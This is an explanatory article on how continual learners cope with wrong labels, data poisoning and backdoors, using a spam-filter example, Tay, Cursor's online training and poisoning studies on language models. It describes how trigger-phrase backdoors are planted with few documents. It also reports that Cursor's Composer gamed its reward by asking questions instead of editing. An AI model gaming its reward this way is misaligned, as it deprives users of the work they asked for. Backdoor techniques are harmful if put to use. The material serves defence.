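# Robustness of continual learning to wrong labels, data poisoning and misleading inputs

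## How systems learn from their users and what can go wrong with the data

Continual learning is the further training of a machine-learning system on new data after its initial training, usually without access to all of the old data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes the system as learning from a "non-stationary stream of data", meaning that the inputs or their correct answers change over time. Examples include a spam filter that retrains on the messages its users report and a code editor whose suggestions change based on what programmers accept. In both cases, people outside the developer's control supply part of the training data, and some of what they supply is wrong.

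For most of the field's history, continual learning meant changing a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but language models have broadened the term. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents built on such models, defines it separately for classical networks, where new experience changes the weights, and for agents, where it may change the weights, the saved state around the model, or both. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts methods by whether they rewrite the model's prompt, its weights or an external memory. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because an engineer can find and delete a false sentence in an agent's saved notes, whereas the effect of a false training example is spread thinly across many weights.

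### Forgetting, and the usual protections against it

A network that learns task A and then task B tends to lose A, often abruptly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that training on B moves the weights that mattered for A, and no example of A is present to push them back. They demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits, using the same images for each new task but shuffling the pixels in a new fixed order, so that every task was equally hard but needed a different solution. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell sharply once training on the second began, and fell further with each later task.

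Mixing the examples of A and B together removes the problem, because training then has to fit both. In replay, the developer does this by keeping a small store of past examples, called the replay buffer, and mixing them into later training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this impractical for large numbers of tasks, since the store would have to grow with each one. But *SuRe* (2025), a paper on choosing which examples to replay when training language models, describes plain replay as the simplest approach and often the most effective.

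Kirkpatrick and colleagues' own remedy was a penalty on changes to important weights, which they named elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, training minimises

$$E_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $E_B(w)$ is the error on task B when the network has weights $w$, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value when training on A ended. $F_i$, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on A rises if that weight moves, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffest for the weights A depends on most. On the shuffled digits, penalizing all weights equally preserved much of A but left too little freedom to learn B, while varying the penalty by weight allowed both. In a harder test on ten Atari games, where human-level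 play on every game would score 10 in total, ordinary training never got above 1, while agents with the penalty learned several games. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

The remaining option is to add new parameters for new material and leave the old ones unchanged. With language models this usually means an adapter, a small set of added weights (LoRA is the common design) that the developer trains while the main model stays fixed. An adapter trained on one task after another can still forget earlier ones, which is one reason to combine it with replay. *MSSR* (2026) and *FOREVER* (2026), two papers on scheduling replay for language models, both favour that combination and consider weight penalties hard to scale because they require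 estimating the importance of billions of weights.

None of these protections checks whether the old knowledge was right. A replay buffer repeats wrongly labelled examples along with correct ones. The springs hold a mistake in place if the weights that encode it scored as important, which makes it slower to correct. Methods that prevent forgetting can therefore prolong the damage from bad data, and developers have to deal with that data separately.

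### One update cycle

Take a webmail provider that retrains its spam filter every night. Bad data can get in, and the provider can stop it, at each of these steps:

1. A message arrives and the filter puts it in the inbox or the spam folder. The user reports it, rescues it or does nothing, and the provider's software turns that behaviour into a label. Many errors start here, because a click is only a rough sign of what someone thinks. The provider can limit how many labels it takes from one account.
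2. The provider accepts or rejects the labelled message as training material. The decision may fall to a fixed rule or to a verifier, meaning a person, a second model or a source check that must approve each item. A wrong label that passes is now treated as fact. The screening can also do harm of its own, if it throws out unusual messages that carry correct labels.
3. Accepted messages go into storage, and some go into the replay buffer. A mistake in tonight's batch does its damage tonight. A mistake in the buffer comes back every night until someone removes it, so the buffer deserves the stricter check.
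4. Training changes the weights. (In an agent with lasting memory, the equivalent step writes a note or a rule.) Here the provider can cap how far any one message, or any one account, moves the filter.
5. The provider releases the new version. Before that it can run the candidate on a trusted test set, a collection of messages with checked labels that users cannot influence, and keep yesterday's filter if the new one does worse. If the fault shows only after release, what remains is rollback, a return to a saved earlier version. That undoes little if the bad messages stay in storage and go into the next night's training.

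Labels can be wrong from the first step, when a system records a user's reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns from programmers' reactions to suggested code. The system records a rejection whenever the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, so someone who reads slowly or answers the phone is recorded as rejecting code they might have accepted.

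### Accident, decline and attack

Suppose a user of the webmail service reports a newsletter as spam, having forgotten that she signed up for it last year. This is label noise, a wrong label given without malicious intent. Such errors come from many people for unrelated reasons, so they partly cancel out when there are enough correct reports of similar messages. They cancel out less when many people make the same mistake, as may well happen with newsletters.

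Suppose that over a year more and more users discover that the spam button is quicker than the unsubscribe link. Each report looks just like hers, but such reports become more common, so a screening threshold that worked in January lets through too many errors by December. The provider has to distinguish this decline in data quality from drift, which is a real change in the mail or in the right answers. For example, if a once-respectable sender sells its address list to fraudsters, a surge of reports against it is correct, and discounting them would be a mistake.

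Finally, a spammer opens several hundred accounts, sends his own advertisements to them and marks each one "not spam". This is data poisoning, because he deliberately supplies training data to make the filter fail. If he puts the same odd phrase in every advertisement, the filter may learn to pass any message containing that phrase while otherwise behaving normally. This is called a backdoor. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a chatbot example in which an attacker slips a lot of foul language into conversation records so that the bot treats it as normal speech and uses it with customers.

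A single wrong label is rarely enough to tell whether it came from a careless user or a spammer. The two differ in their pattern over many labels and in how they respond to a defence. Spammers, unlike careless users, change their habits when the provider tightens a threshold.

### How a mistake produces more of itself

The spam filter also determines which mail its users see, and therefore which mistakes they can correct. Suppose it wrongly hides 100 invoices from a new accounting service. Ten recipients check the spam folder and mark theirs as not spam, while the other 90 never look. If the provider treats a missing correction as agreement, that night's training data contains ten correct labels for these invoices and 90 wrong ones that repeat the filter's own error. The next version classifies the invoices as spam with more confidence, fewer people see them, and the correction rate falls.

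This loop can arise without an attacker, and more data of the same kind makes it worse. The loop can be broken with evidence that the filter did not influence, for instance a random sample of hidden messages that a person checks. An attacker can also exploit the loop, since they only have to introduce the first error, and the system then generates more wrong labels.

### What is known about Tay

The usual cautionary tale about learning from users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft meant it to chat like a young American. By the following day it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler, and Microsoft had taken it offline.

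Microsoft published its explanation, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that Friday. It said the team had built in filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before launch, and then "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The statement does not identify the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned.

Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies, as The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) showed. A user typed "repeat after me" and Tay repeated what followed. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* described a user who failed to get an anti-Semitic remark from the bot through ordinary conversation and then got one with the repeat command. It also traced how word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. The copied tweets are not evidence of learning, because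 a program that never changed would have produced them given the same command.

Other outputs are harder to explain. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied with a remark about Hitler that nobody had dictated. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), in MIT Technology Review, describes an obscene reply that Tay gave to the reporter's mild teasing. Tay may have learned such replies from users that day or from its original training on public data, which Microsoft said it had cleaned. The Verge noted that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and professed to love it, which is inconsistent with a steady shift towards the attackers' views.

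Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that learned from conversation. Fortune (2016) quoted its pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and an earlier launch-day report in Fortune (2016) said that Tay recorded conversations to tailor its replies to each person. An e-mailed statement reprinted by The Verge also connected the inappropriate replies with the bot's learning. These statements do not establish whether conversations changed the model's weights, filled a store of phrases, or affected only later replies to the same user.

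Later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says Tay internalised the trolls' language. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a case record drawn from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states as fact that attackers skewed the bot's training data. Neither quotes Microsoft on the mechanism. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues instead that the repeat command was a rule left over from older scripted chatbot software and had nothing to do with learning. As far as these accounts show, Microsoft has not confirmed that either. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had "learned", and that still seems right.

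Tay is therefore weak evidence about data poisoning but better evidence about the acceptance step. CNN (2016) observed that the filtering of the original data did not seem to extend to what Tay took in from the public after launch. That would be a gap in the acceptance step whatever the bot did with that material.

### Systems that now update from their users

Systems that update from live user behaviour are still unusual, but the code-editor company Cursor has described two of its own in some detail. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts adaptation after deployment as part of continual learning, alongside the older work on forgetting.

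One system that learns from its users is Cursor's Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and is trained on which suggestions users accept or reject. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when a numerical reward follows them. This method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data from it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. By Jain's account, most other providers release a new model every few months. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users benefited from fewer interruptions.

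Jain gives a simplified reward that can show the effect of wrong labels. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model should show it whenever $p$ exceeds 25%. If a share $e$ of real acceptances is recorded as rejections, as might happen with a ten-second timeout, the expected reward becomes $p(1-e) - 0.25$ and the threshold rises to $0.25/(1-e)$. With one acceptance in five lost, the model shows a suggestion only when $p$ is above about 31%, and the suggestions it withholds generate no feedback that could reveal the error.

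The other system is Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a full training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs the candidate through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Cursor reports modest gains from a live comparison, in which Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The reward signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* similarly reports that online reinforcement learning in general absorbs changed knowledge well but is highly sensitive to noisy or unstable rewards.

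Composer's own behaviour distorted its next training data twice. In one case, Cursor had been discarding interactions in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. This meant that Composer received no penalty for issuing a broken command on a task it was likely to fail, and training made broken commands more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping those interactions and counting them as failures. In the other case, the reward depended partly on the edits the model made, so Composer could avoid a bad score by not making an edit. It increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the rate of editing began to fall until Cursor changed the reward.

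Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a safeguard that simulated training lacks, because real users quickly object when a model games its reward. This is plausible for a broken command but less so for a polite question in place of an edit, and by their own account they found the falling edit rate through monitoring. Both faults arose from people using the product in good faith, and neither of Cursor's posts discusses users who accept or reject suggestions to mislead the model.

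## Deciding how much corruption the system must withstand

Before choosing defences, the provider of a continual learner has to write down which errors it expects and which attackers it intends to resist. A claim such as "the filter tolerates 20% wrong labels" is too vague to test, because the damage depends on which examples are mislabelled.

### Where honest mistakes fall

Suppose the webmail provider sorts mail into personal messages, newsletters and spam, receives equal numbers of each, and finds that 20% of its users' labels are wrong. Those mistakes could follow any of the three patterns below. Each row shows the labels users give to 100 messages of one true type. All figures are hypothetical.

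Under symmetric noise with $K$ classes and a noise rate $\delta$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\delta$ and changes to each other class with probability $\delta/(K-1)$.

| True type | Labelled personal | Labelled newsletter | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Newsletter | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Spam | 10 | 10 | 80 |

A researcher can produce this pattern from any clean dataset with a few lines of code, but people usually make a different kind of mistake, confusing things that resemble each other. In asymmetric noise, also called class-conditional noise, the chance of each mistake depends on the true class.

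| True type | Labelled personal | Labelled newsletter | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Newsletter | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| Spam | 1 | 17 | 82 |

Instance-dependent noise also varies within a class. Here half the messages of each type are easy to recognise and half are hard, such as newsletters from a shop the user has forgotten.

| True type | Labelled personal | Labelled newsletter | Labelled spam |
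|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, easy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal, hard | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Newsletter, easy | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Newsletter, hard | 4 | 30 | 66 |
| Spam, easy | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Spam, hard | 2 | 30 | 68 |

Averaging the easy and hard rows gives exactly the asymmetric table, so a provider that measures error rates only by class cannot tell the two cases apart. But users label 66 of every 100 hard newsletters as spam, so these mistakes do not cancel out.

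*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produced such noise by degrading clean data and recording how a pool of classifiers labelled the result. As an image loses contrast, a dog's fur and snout disappear and its outline could be a cat's. Speckle closes the top of a handwritten 4 until it looks like a 9. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of this data in ways they did not when unreliable raters caused errors at comparable rates. The labels came from classifiers, so the result may not fully apply to human mistakes. It is still a good reason to specify an error rate for the hard cases as well as an average, which requires someone to check a sample of the hard cases by hand.

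### What an attacker sees, changes and wants

A specification for attackers has to cover what they know. A spammer, for example, can at least see which of his own messages reach the inbox. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note about attacks on future AI companies, considers attacks by outsiders, employees and misaligned AI systems. It proposes testing a defence against attackers with increasing powers: inserting large amounts of data at any point in training, practising against the defender's screening methods, and inspecting the model's weights partway through training. The provider of a public service should assume from the start that attackers can practise against its screening, since anyone can open an account, report some messages and see what gets through.

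Attackers also differ in what they can change. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) simulates an attacker who stamps a three-pixel-wide white square on training images and relabels them, so he must control both input and label. The spammer controls both within his own accounts. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers controls the rating but can influence the answer only through the question. In a system that trains on items as they arrive, an attacker can also influence their order by choosing when to submit them. Shuffling each night's data removes most of that influence.

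The amount of data an attacker controls depends on who they are. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work usually limited attackers to 5% of the training data or less, because an outsider has to avoid alerting whoever builds the model. A malicious builder has no such limit and could poison the entire training set.

Finally, the provider has to know the attacker's goal to choose what to measure. If the attacker wants general failure, errors on ordinary inputs will rise. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this in language models as the relative increase in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on clean material. If the attacker wants one targeted error, such as getting a rival's newsletter blocked, average accuracy may not change, so the provider has to test that sender's mail.

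Testing for a backdoor requires measuring the attack success rate when the trigger is present, behaviour on ordinary inputs, and behaviour on phrases that resemble the trigger. Ordinary testing alone can miss a backdoor completely. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the training data, and the models never produced the planted output on a standard set of clean prompts after any stage of later training. An attacker might also try to make a model forget an older ability by supplying examples whose updates overwrite it. The provider can detect this only by continuing to test old abilities, such as recognising a type of fraud that has been rare for a year.

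### The limits on what any learner can tolerate

Random mistakes are surprisingly easy to survive. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied two-class problems in which each label has the same independent chance $\eta$ of being flipped. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from earlier searches, some of which gave the wrong result. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with the recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

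$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often, so the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule that errs on one traveller in ten disagrees with 42%. Chance could easily hide that gap in 100 searches, but in 10,000 it is about 200 disagreements, which is hard to miss. When $\eta$ is one half, the labels are random and the gap disappears.

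This result holds only if a finite set of candidate rules includes a correct one and errors are equally likely everywhere. Even then, Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take infeasibly long. With more classes, symmetric noise is even less harmful, because the correct label remains the most common one until the noise rate reaches $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes, or two thirds for three. The correct label is not the most common one for the hard newsletters, where only 30 of 100 labels are right and most of the wrong ones agree with each other.

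The amount of corruption a system can withstand also depends on its learning algorithm. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, describes an algorithm that starts with a long list of conditions and permanently deletes any condition that a positive example violates. It works well with clean data, but a single wrong label can make it delete a correct condition for good. Only algorithms that base their decisions on statistics from many examples benefit from the high tolerance for random errors, so a system that writes a permanent rule after one user correction does not benefit from it.

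Deliberate errors are far more damaging. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that each training example has a probability $b$ of coming from an adversary who knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the state of the learning algorithm, and who can supply any example. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ unless $b$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Equivalently, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $b/(1-b)$, which is about 5.3% when 5% of the data is malicious.

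Their proof makes two opposite situations look the same. Suppose two accounting firms send invoices by e-mail, one honest and one fraudulent, and the filter has to learn which is which. The attacker supplied 50 of the 1,000 training messages labelled legitimate, all of them invoices from the fraudulent firm. Of the other 950, 50 came from the honest firm, so each firm has 50 messages labelled legitimate. The attacker also adds invoices from the honest firm to the messages labelled fraudulent, so that the two firms have equal numbers there too. The data would look the same if the firms swapped roles, so the algorithm can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it blocks all of the honest firm's mail, which is 50 in 950, or 5.3%, of legitimate messages.

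This explains why the two limits are so far apart. Random errors affect all kinds of mail equally, so correct labels stay in the majority everywhere. The attacker puts all his errors where honest examples are scarce, so 5% of the data makes up half of the evidence about these two firms. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes more generally that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy at any random noise rate below one half, while in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error.

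The 5.3% is a limit on guarantees, and a real attacker who knows less may well do less harm. A provider also can't count on reaching that limit. Kearns and Li show that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training data works, given enough data, if $b$ is below a quarter of $\varepsilon$. With 5% malicious data, that guarantees only an error of at most about 20%.

A learner tolerates much less corruption when it sees only positive examples or only negative ones. For rules that require several yes-or-no features to hold together, Kearns and Li prove that such a learner can tolerate a malicious share of less than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error $\varepsilon$ of 10%, the limit is 0.1%. The same bound holds for random flips. An email provider that records spam reports but ignores messages that users move out of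 the spam folder is in a similar position, and could tolerate more corruption by collecting both.

### Shares and counts

The Kearns-Li limit is a share of the data, and many experiments also state the amount of poisoned data as a share. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, for instance, poisons 5%, 10% and 20% of its images. But an attacker has to produce a number of items, and a small share of a large dataset is still a large number. In a dataset of a million examples, 1% is 10,000 items. If 250 items (0.025%) are enough, a provider that assumes the attacker needs 1% overestimates how many he must produce by a factor of forty.

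Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that a small number of poisoned documents can be enough, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

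The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising the perplexity of the text after the trigger by more than 200. A rise of 50 already meant visible degradation. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

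Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data directly, from 0.1% to 5%. They resumed training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. More were needed when they were packed densely into the same batches, possibly because the model then received fewer separate updates on poisoned data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

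Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not show that attacks planted in the original training survive realistic safety training afterwards. They also did not test a system that retrains every night, where later clean data might gradually remove a backdoor or a replay buffer might keep renewing it.

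The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) concludes too broadly that the success of poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples and not on their rate. A made-up trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean examples do little to contradict what the model learns about it. This may be why adding more clean examples did not help. But an attacker who wants the filter to misjudge ordinary mail has to compete with honest labels on the same kind of mail, so the share of poisoned samples should matter. For a targeted error, the relevant share is the one among similar examples. If only 50 honest messages in a million come from the accounting firm, 50 false ones are enough to match them.

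According to the survey, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million images with captions, for about $60. That is some 40,000 images, so even a tiny share of a dataset may be a large number of examples and cheap to poison.

### Budgets in time

Counts have a weakness of their own, which Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out: one person can pose as many users, so the provider may have no sound basis for any maximum. They propose limiting the attacker's time instead. If $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the arrival times of the earliest and latest poisoned items, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is when data collection ends, then

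$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

Suppose the provider trains on mail received up to 30 June, and the spammer was active from 11 to 15 June. The attack has an earliness of 20 days and a duration of 5 days, whether he submitted 50 messages or 50,000. Any legitimate messages he removed from the data also count as poisoned items.

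The definitions assume that attackers cannot set the timestamps, although they can still choose when to act, or block an honest item and resubmit it later. For e-mail, the timestamp must therefore be the time the provider's server received the message, because the sender can write any date in the message itself.

A time budget suits a data stream because the provider already logs arrival times and retrains at regular intervals. The spammer may find it easy to open another hundred accounts, but he cannot go back and start last month. Everything that arrived before he began is free of his influence, so the provider can compare with or return to older data and models. Wang and Feizi built their benchmark on such a stream, using 191,939 news headlines from 71 months. Each month, the classifier is retrained and then sorts the next month's headlines. They also show that voting among models trained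 on different months can guarantee that attacks of limited duration won't change some predictions.

A patient attacker can get around a time budget. Sending one poisoned message a night would pass almost any daily limit, but over a year it adds up to 365 messages, more than the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Wang and Feizi note that a provider can combine limits on time and number, which seems the sensible choice for most systems.

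### A specification for the webmail filter

The following specification assumes the filter receives a million new labels a night. The numbers are examples, and a real provider would base them on its own records and on what its users can accept.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | A filter for personal mail, newsletters and spam that retrains nightly on 1,000,000 new labels and a replay buffer |
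| Honest errors | Up to 20% wrong labels overall and 40% for newsletters, with more errors on hard messages; staff check groups where most labels may be wrong |
| Attacker | An outsider with up to 500 accounts; employees need separate controls |
| What he sees | Where his own messages land and how the screening works, but not the weights, the trusted test set or other users' mail |
| What he can change | The text and timing of messages he sends and the labels from his accounts, but not server timestamps or the training order within a night |
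| Count | Two accepted labels per account per night, so at most 1,000 a night (0.1%) and 14,000 in one campaign |
| Time | Duration of up to 14 days and earliness of up to 30 |
| General failure | Error on the trusted test set rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points |
| Targeted error | No chosen sender's mail changes folder because of the attacker's labels |
| Backdoor | Adding a trigger phrase lets through no more than 1% of spam that the filter would otherwise catch |
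| Forgetting | Detection of last year's fraud types falls by no more than 1 percentage point |

The limit for general failure can be met in theory, since a malicious share of 0.1% only rules out guaranteeing an error rate below about 0.1%. The targeted error is harder to prevent because the spammer can outvote the real recipients of any sender whose mail gets fewer than 1,000 honest labels a night, which probably includes most small businesses.

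Meeting the backdoor limit also takes more than diluting the attack with a million honest labels. A campaign of 14,000 labels is 56 times the 250 documents that were enough to backdoor the language models. Those figures do not transfer directly to a spam filter, but if the provider wanted to stay below the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor, it could accept only about seven labels a night from all 500 accounts together. A cap on each account cannot achieve that, so the provider would also have to recognise accounts that act together.

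## Finding wrong labels and keeping them out of stored examples

The webmail specification allows one in five labels from honest users to be wrong. Staff cannot check a million labels a night, so most methods for finding the wrong ones look for labels that the model is slow to fit.

### Why networks fit correct labels first

During training, a network gives each possible label a probability, and its error on an example is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label. Suppose users label 80 of 100 similar newsletters correctly and call the other 20 personal mail or spam more or less at random. The network can reduce its loss on 80 examples at once by linking the features these messages share to the label "newsletter". No shared feature distinguishes the other 20, so the network has to memorise them one by one, which takes many more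 passes over the data. Partway through training, it may give all 100 messages a probability of 0.8 for newsletter and 0.1 for each other type. Its loss is then about 0.2 on a correct label and 2.3 on a wrong one.

The small-loss criterion treats low-loss examples as correct and sets the rest aside. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, the two methods that Islam and colleagues tested, both depend on it. Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to train on, so that neither keeps reinforcing its own mistakes. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses, one for the probably correct labels and one for the probably wrong ones. It then discards the doubtful labels but still trains on their inputs.

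Developers have to apply the criterion early. A network that keeps training eventually memorises the wrong labels too, and the gap in loss closes.

### Why the gap shrinks in a model that is already trained

Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, explain that a continual learner fits new data, including wrong labels, faster than a model trained from scratch because it builds on what it already knows. Replay makes this worse because the model sees the same few stored examples repeatedly. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 40% of the labels were wrong. By the second task, the losses on correctly and wrongly labelled examples in the buffer had become indistinguishable.

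The effect is large enough that more training can reduce accuracy. CNLL, a method from 2022, collects incoming examples in several buffers, uses the small-loss criterion to pick out the clean ones, and learns from the others without relying on their labels. When Millunzi and colleagues tested it with unlimited storage on the same noisy photographs, it reached 57.3% accuracy after one pass over each task's data and 43.4% after 50 passes.

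The webmail provider could instead use yesterday's filter to measure the loss on each message before training on it. This avoids memorisation but can discard correct labels. If yesterday's filter wrongly treats invoices from a new accounting service as spam, the few users who mark them as legitimate supply labels with a very high loss, and a small-loss rule would discard these corrections even though the filter needs them.

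### Correcting the loss, and comparing models

Loss correction leaves the wrong labels in the data and changes what the model has to predict. The developer supplies a noise table $T$, like the asymmetric table for the webmail filter, in which $T_{ij}$ is the chance that users give label $j$ to a message of true type $i$. If the model gives true type $i$ the probability $p_i$, the matching probability for a recorded label $j$ is

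$$q_j = \sum_i p_i \, T_{ij}$$

Training then compares $q$, instead of $p$, with the recorded labels. In the earlier table, users labelled 38% of newsletters as spam. A model that is certain a message is a newsletter therefore predicts the label "spam" with probability 0.38, and its loss is only about 1 when a user chooses that label. Without the correction, the loss would have no upper limit, and training would push the model strongly towards the wrong answer.

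The table is hard to get. *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier methods, including one that estimates it with an extra network layer and another that also uses a small set of checked labels. Even an accurate table gives only one error rate for each pair of classes, so it would undercorrect for the hard newsletters, 66% of which users labelled as spam.

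Another family of methods looks for disagreement between models. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, and flags any label that conflicts with the prediction of the model that never saw it. That model could not have memorised the label, so an isolated mistake should stand out. But a mistake that many users share will appear in all five parts, and all five models will learn it.

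### How a noisy buffer speeds up forgetting

Wrong labels seem to do more harm in a small buffer than in a large dataset. Kim and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels changed at random. One network trained on all the digits together, while another trained on five tasks of two digits each, with a replay buffer of 300 randomly sampled examples. The table shows their final accuracy in per cent.

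| Training | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits together | 94.5 | 90.5 | 79.8 |
| Five tasks in turn, with replay | 58.6 | 41.8 | 27.2 |

The first network also had 50 passes over the data, so forgetting does not explain the whole gap between the rows. A more informative comparison is how much accuracy each network lost when wrong labels rose from 20% to 60%, which was 15 points for the first network and 31 for the network with replay. Kim and colleagues tracked accuracy on the first pair of digits as later tasks arrived, and it fell more sharply when the labels were noisier. On CIFAR-10 they saw unusually fast forgetting at every noise level.

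Wrongly labelled examples in the replay buffer are a likely cause of errors. A buffer of 300 examples holds about 30 per digit. If 40% of the labels are wrong, about 12 of the 30 examples labelled "3" show some other digit, and after the task ends the network sees no other examples labelled "3". Each replay of those 12 trains the network to give a wrong answer for a digit it may previously have recognised.

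Methods designed for large noisy datasets helped little. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, replay reached 18.5% accuracy, and adding a loss designed for noisy labels raised this to only 18.8%. Kim and colleagues think such methods can't identify wrong labels without far more data than a buffer holds. They concluded that wrong labels have to be removed before they enter the buffer.

### Buffer purity, and what it costs

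Buffer purity, the share of stored examples with correct labels, depends on the incoming data as well as the filter. Suppose 40% of 1,000 incoming labels are wrong, and a filter keeps 90% of the correctly labelled examples and 20% of the wrongly labelled ones. It keeps 540 of the 600 right examples and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so the purity is 540/620, or 87%. In general, if a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and the filter keeps a share $r$ of the right examples and a share $w$ of the wrong ones,

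$$\text{purity} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,r}{(1-\eta)\,r + \eta\,w}$$

The same filter gives 95% purity when 20% of the labels are wrong but only 75% when 60% are. A provider that tests its filter only once may not notice that the buffer is getting worse.

An average of 87% can also hide a serious problem. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 examples are hard, such as newsletters that look like spam, and users label only 30% of those correctly. Overall, the hypothetical filter below matches the figures above.

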